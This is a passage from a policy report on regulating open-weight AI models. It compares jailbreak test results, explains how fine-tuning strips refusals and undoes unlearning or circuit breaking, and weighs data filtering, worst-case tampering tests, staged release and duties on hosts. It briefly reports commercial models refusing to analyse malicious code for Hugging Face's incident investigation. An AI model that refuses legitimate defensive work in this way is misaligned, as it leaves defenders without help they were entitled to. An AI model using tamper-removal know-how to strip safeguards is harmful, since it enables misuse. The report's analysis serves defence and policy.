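| CAISI on GLM-5.2's capabilities | Published weights on CAISI's servers | Off |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2's safeguards | Published weights on CAISI's servers | On |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Before Moonshot published the weights | Off |
| Struppek and colleagues on DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's hosted service | No closed models tested |

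The American models were tested with their filters off, so the 28.5 steps they reached in the network attack measure their capability, not how many steps their safeguards would have allowed. Kimi K3 reached 17 steps with its safeguards on, which made no difference.

In the tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, the American models had their filters and GLM-5.2 had none. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis similarly tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without filters. This is a fair way to compare what an attacker could get from each model, but it doesn't reliably show which developer trains its models better. A closed model may also refuse very little without its filters, as the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did in one of SecureBio's biology tests.

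None of the tests in the table covers models with weights altered to remove refusals. CAISI says its results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound because they measure only misuse through prompts.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI carried out one of the few tests of altered weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level for biological risk. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in releasing it, but this is the right experiment because it measures how capable a determined attacker could make the model.

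Closed models can also be easy to break, as FAR.AI found with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 60% for safety on one set of attacks that used images, according to *A Safety Report*, a summary of the tests by Ma and colleagues.

There is much less evidence that open-weight models have caused harm than that their safeguards are weak. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-assisted terrorist attack as still to come. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since nobody can monitor downloaded copies the way Anthropic monitors its users' accounts.

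The tests also count dangerous answers but mostly leave out the benefits of open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. Hall reports that they refused to examine some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. A stricter model might have left the company less able to investigate.

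### Improvement without a legal requirement

Some open-weight developers have improved their safeguards, or started with fairly good ones, although no law required their models to resist jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack nine months after CAISI found large weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In Arena's December test, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied with dangerous requests in 3.6% of runs, the lowest rate. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, 8.4%.

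TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Kimi K2, an earlier model, resisted only 42% of jailbreak attempts in a test by Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI. Comparing this result with Arena's doesn't show how much Moonshot's models improved, because Arena tested how agents respond to dangerous requests and Holistic AI tested resistance to jailbreaks. Any improvement may be partly a response to the refusal tests that Chinese regulators apply to AI services offered to the public.

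Outsiders can also make an open-weight model safer. Ticong reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a safer version of DeepSeek R1, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Anyone can still use the original, so such versions help careful businesses more than they hinder attackers.

A developer's good results with one model don't guarantee good results with its next. MiniMax M2 resisted all the jailbreaks in Holistic AI's test, as Claude did, but M3.1 Flash, a later MiniMax model, was the most compliant of the 15 models in Arena's test. The tests and the kinds of model differ, so MiniMax's safeguards may not have got worse. Still, a business that chose M3.1 Flash because of M2's score would have been badly misled. Voluntary improvement has been real but uneven, and when open-weight developers do nothing, a later change of policy can't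 recall the copies already released.

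## What can be required of developers who publish model weights

Filters and account monitoring, the strongest safeguards against misuse, aren't included in published weights, so a law requiring every developer to adopt them would do little to prevent misuse of downloaded models. Lawmakers who want to cover open-weight developers need measures that take effect before the weights are published, or that apply to a company that still controls access to the model.

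### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text a model learns from, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons. Any training document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier for a second check. More than 90% of documents didn't need one, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

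They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects and did no worse on tests of general ability. To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, they fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 small adjustments called steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

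O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think good data would be harder for an attacker to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned, though a person could do the same search without the model.

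Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To restore the medical knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Filtering may also work better as models get bigger. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found in 2026 that it reduced the targeted knowledge more in larger models, but their largest had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

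OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on more biology. A law that merely required "filtering" might therefore achieve very little.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Much of the danger in biology comes from specific facts found in a small share of documents, but cyberattacks draw heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

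Biologists would lose a useful tool if their subject were filtered out of every model's training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that closed developers could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered model's weights and host the unfiltered model for vetted scientists.

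Filtering costs little, and outsiders can check it more easily than most safeguards, because anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune a published model and see what it learns. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. Lawmakers could already require developers of highly capable open-weight models to filter material on biological weapons and publish the results of tampering tests. They should wait for evidence from larger models before setting a minimum number of fine-tuning steps that a model must withstand.

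### Training that resists removal

Other methods are meant to keep a model from using knowledge it already has. Unlearning is meant to erase that knowledge, while circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations whenever a dangerous subject comes up. Researchers test these methods by fine-tuning the protected model and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

The suppressed capability usually returns quickly. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that as few as ten unrelated examples have been enough to break leading unlearning methods. It also warns that common tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are.

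Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering because it made filtered models much worse at using dangerous information from a prompt. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Newer proposals would keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer withholds at release, or make the weights run only with an authorised decryption key, but nobody has shown that either approach works on a leading model.

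*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem. A law requiring such resistance would be technology-forcing, since no developer has a method for the others to copy.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent can still test how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss before release. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

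A version trained only to stop refusing was otherwise about as capable as the original. The version trained for biology improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web, while the one trained for hacking hardly improved.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and the company's safety advisory group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

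The question about other open models tests marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become and probably overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk. But OpenAI acknowledges that its training data were limited and its tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

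Thinking Machines ran a similar study on its Inkling models and reported in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that versions trained to comply with harmful requests were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. At least two developers have now used the method, and a regulator could require it of others whose models approach the frontier. Outside testers should repeat the most important parts, because both companies were judging products they wanted to release.

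Marginal risk is a poor test on its own, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator scores models for danger from 0 to 100 and considers 70 unacceptable. The most dangerous open-weight model scores 50, and a new one may exceed the current maximum by up to 3 points. Seven releases could each pass and still take the maximum over the limit:

50 + (7 × 3) = 71

One careless developer can have the same effect in a single step. If it publishes a model that scores 71, no later model with that score adds marginal risk by this measure.

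OpenAI warns that a series of small increases in risk could lead to high or critical danger, and recommends considering absolute risk as well. A law could do this by combining the marginal test with a fixed ceiling on risk. Below the ceiling, the marginal test would determine how much scrutiny a release needs. If a model's altered versions exceeded the ceiling, the developer could not publish its weights, whatever its rivals had published. This ban would need a stronger justification than a requirement to run tests.

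### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also widen access in stages before publishing weights. Thinking Machines describes starting with people who defend computer systems, then giving the public monitored access. Its Tinker service adds an intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights. The company can then watch for misuse, and it can withdraw access or decide not to publish the weights if the evidence is bad.

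Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access and published the weights last, according to the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai developed with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Moonshot moved faster with Kimi K3, launching the model on 16 July and publishing its weights on 27 July.

A law could require developers to wait a minimum period between launching a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights, if the model is above a certain capability. A 90-day wait would have given defenders almost three more months with Kimi K3 while Moonshot still controlled access. The developer would lose some publicity and users, particularly if foreign rivals did not have to wait. The delay would also achieve little unless defenders had access to the model and used the time to fix their systems.

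### Duties on companies that host open models

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models themselves. The most capable may need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Many users therefore rely on hosting companies, which can add filters and monitor accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act.

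A diffusion mandate fits companies that host open-weight models well. A host controls its servers just as a closed developer does, so a regulator could set the same limits on successful attacks and over-refusal, and test the service from outside. The host could use one text filter for many models but would have to adjust and test it for each. The rule should cover both the model's developer and companies that resell access. Otherwise, customers could avoid the filter by switching provider, as they could with Kimi K3.

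Websites that distribute weights without running them, such as Hugging Face, have less control. They can remove copies advertised as never refusing requests, require identification for the riskiest downloads and pass on safety warnings. But people have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

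Duties on hosts would not stop anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, including governments, well-funded criminals, and ordinary people using smaller models. Hosts can stop many casual misusers, but the remaining attackers may be the most capable.

### Reaching developers in other countries

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a European or American law would have to influence companies based elsewhere. Governments have several ways to do this:

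| Means | What it could compel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Tests before release and filters on services sold locally | A developer can close its local service and leave the weights online |
| Chip and cloud controls | Safeguards, if a government makes them a condition of a licence | Models that are already public stay public |
| Government purchasing | Safeguards in products that the government buys | Private users can choose other products |
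| Agreement between governments | Tests, staged release or limits on publication in every country that signs | Each government has to agree and enforce it |

Market access rules affect hosts most immediately. A government can fine a host that serves local customers without a filter, wherever the model came from. It has less power over a foreign developer that earns little in its market and has already published the weights.

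Chip and cloud controls can slow developers down, but a delay doesn't make the eventual model safer. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that limits on overseas data centres, together with American companies' measures against distillation, are delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that a shortage of computing power is one reason China supports open weights, because publishing them lets developers around the world help improve its models. Tighter controls could therefore encourage developers to publish more weights.

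Attempts to control the weights themselves have failed. A US rule announced in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

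In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the United States seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms it names. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which describes a response that includes bans on government purchases. A purchase ban gives a Chinese developer no reason to improve its safeguards, because the government won't buy the model however safe it is. An offer to buy any model that passes a published test would give it a reason.

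Only the Chinese government can directly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could change their minds. The commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Cheung and Wang also describe a plan by Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, that was still a proposal as of August. Under it, developers would only have to register basic models, the government would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models would generally stay closed.

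An agreement between governments would be easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones, because each side could download the other's models, fine-tune them and check whether dangerous knowledge returned. Chinese regulators could also ask other companies to adopt practices that a domestic competitor, Z.ai, has already accepted through its staged release and its work on the framework.

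### The case for open weights

Any such requirement could reduce the considerable benefits of publishing weights. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusals comes from open-weight models. Thinking Machines points out that researchers found the "refusal direction", and learned that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, only because they could study weights directly. Developers could give selected researchers private access instead, but would then be choosing who can look for their mistakes.

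Open weights also make their users less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, and a government can adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. Just Security notes that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model themselves. A developer also cannot switch off a model that users have already downloaded. Customers of closed models can lose access, as they did in June 2026 when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply with the US export order.

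Sharma (2026) replies in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that free models can create a different kind of dependence, because Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the technology around them. That is a good reason to be careful about cloud contracts, but users who have the weights can at least change suppliers.

Open-weight models also increase competition, because they cost much less to use than comparable closed ones and small companies can build products on them. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports that more than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter against premature restrictions by early August. Some signatories presumably stand to gain commercially from open models, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. According to Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world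 towards Chinese models.

Defenders use open models too. The winners of a US government contest in AI cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. But attackers can use the same models and may exploit a flaw before its owner repairs it. Nobody knows which side gains more, and the answer could change as models improve.

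These arguments are strong against banning open-weight models or requiring safeguards that only a closed service can provide. They are much weaker against requiring developers to filter data on biological weapons or test altered versions before release, since developers can do both and still publish the weights. Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Lawmakers can protect most of the benefits by applying these duties only to models near the frontier, which would spare the great majority of open-weight developers.

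The hardest case is a very useful model that fails the worst-case test. Hosted fine-tuning would let people adapt it without receiving the weights, and Thinking Machines believes this captures most of the benefits of openness. But users would still depend on the host, which could change or withdraw the model.
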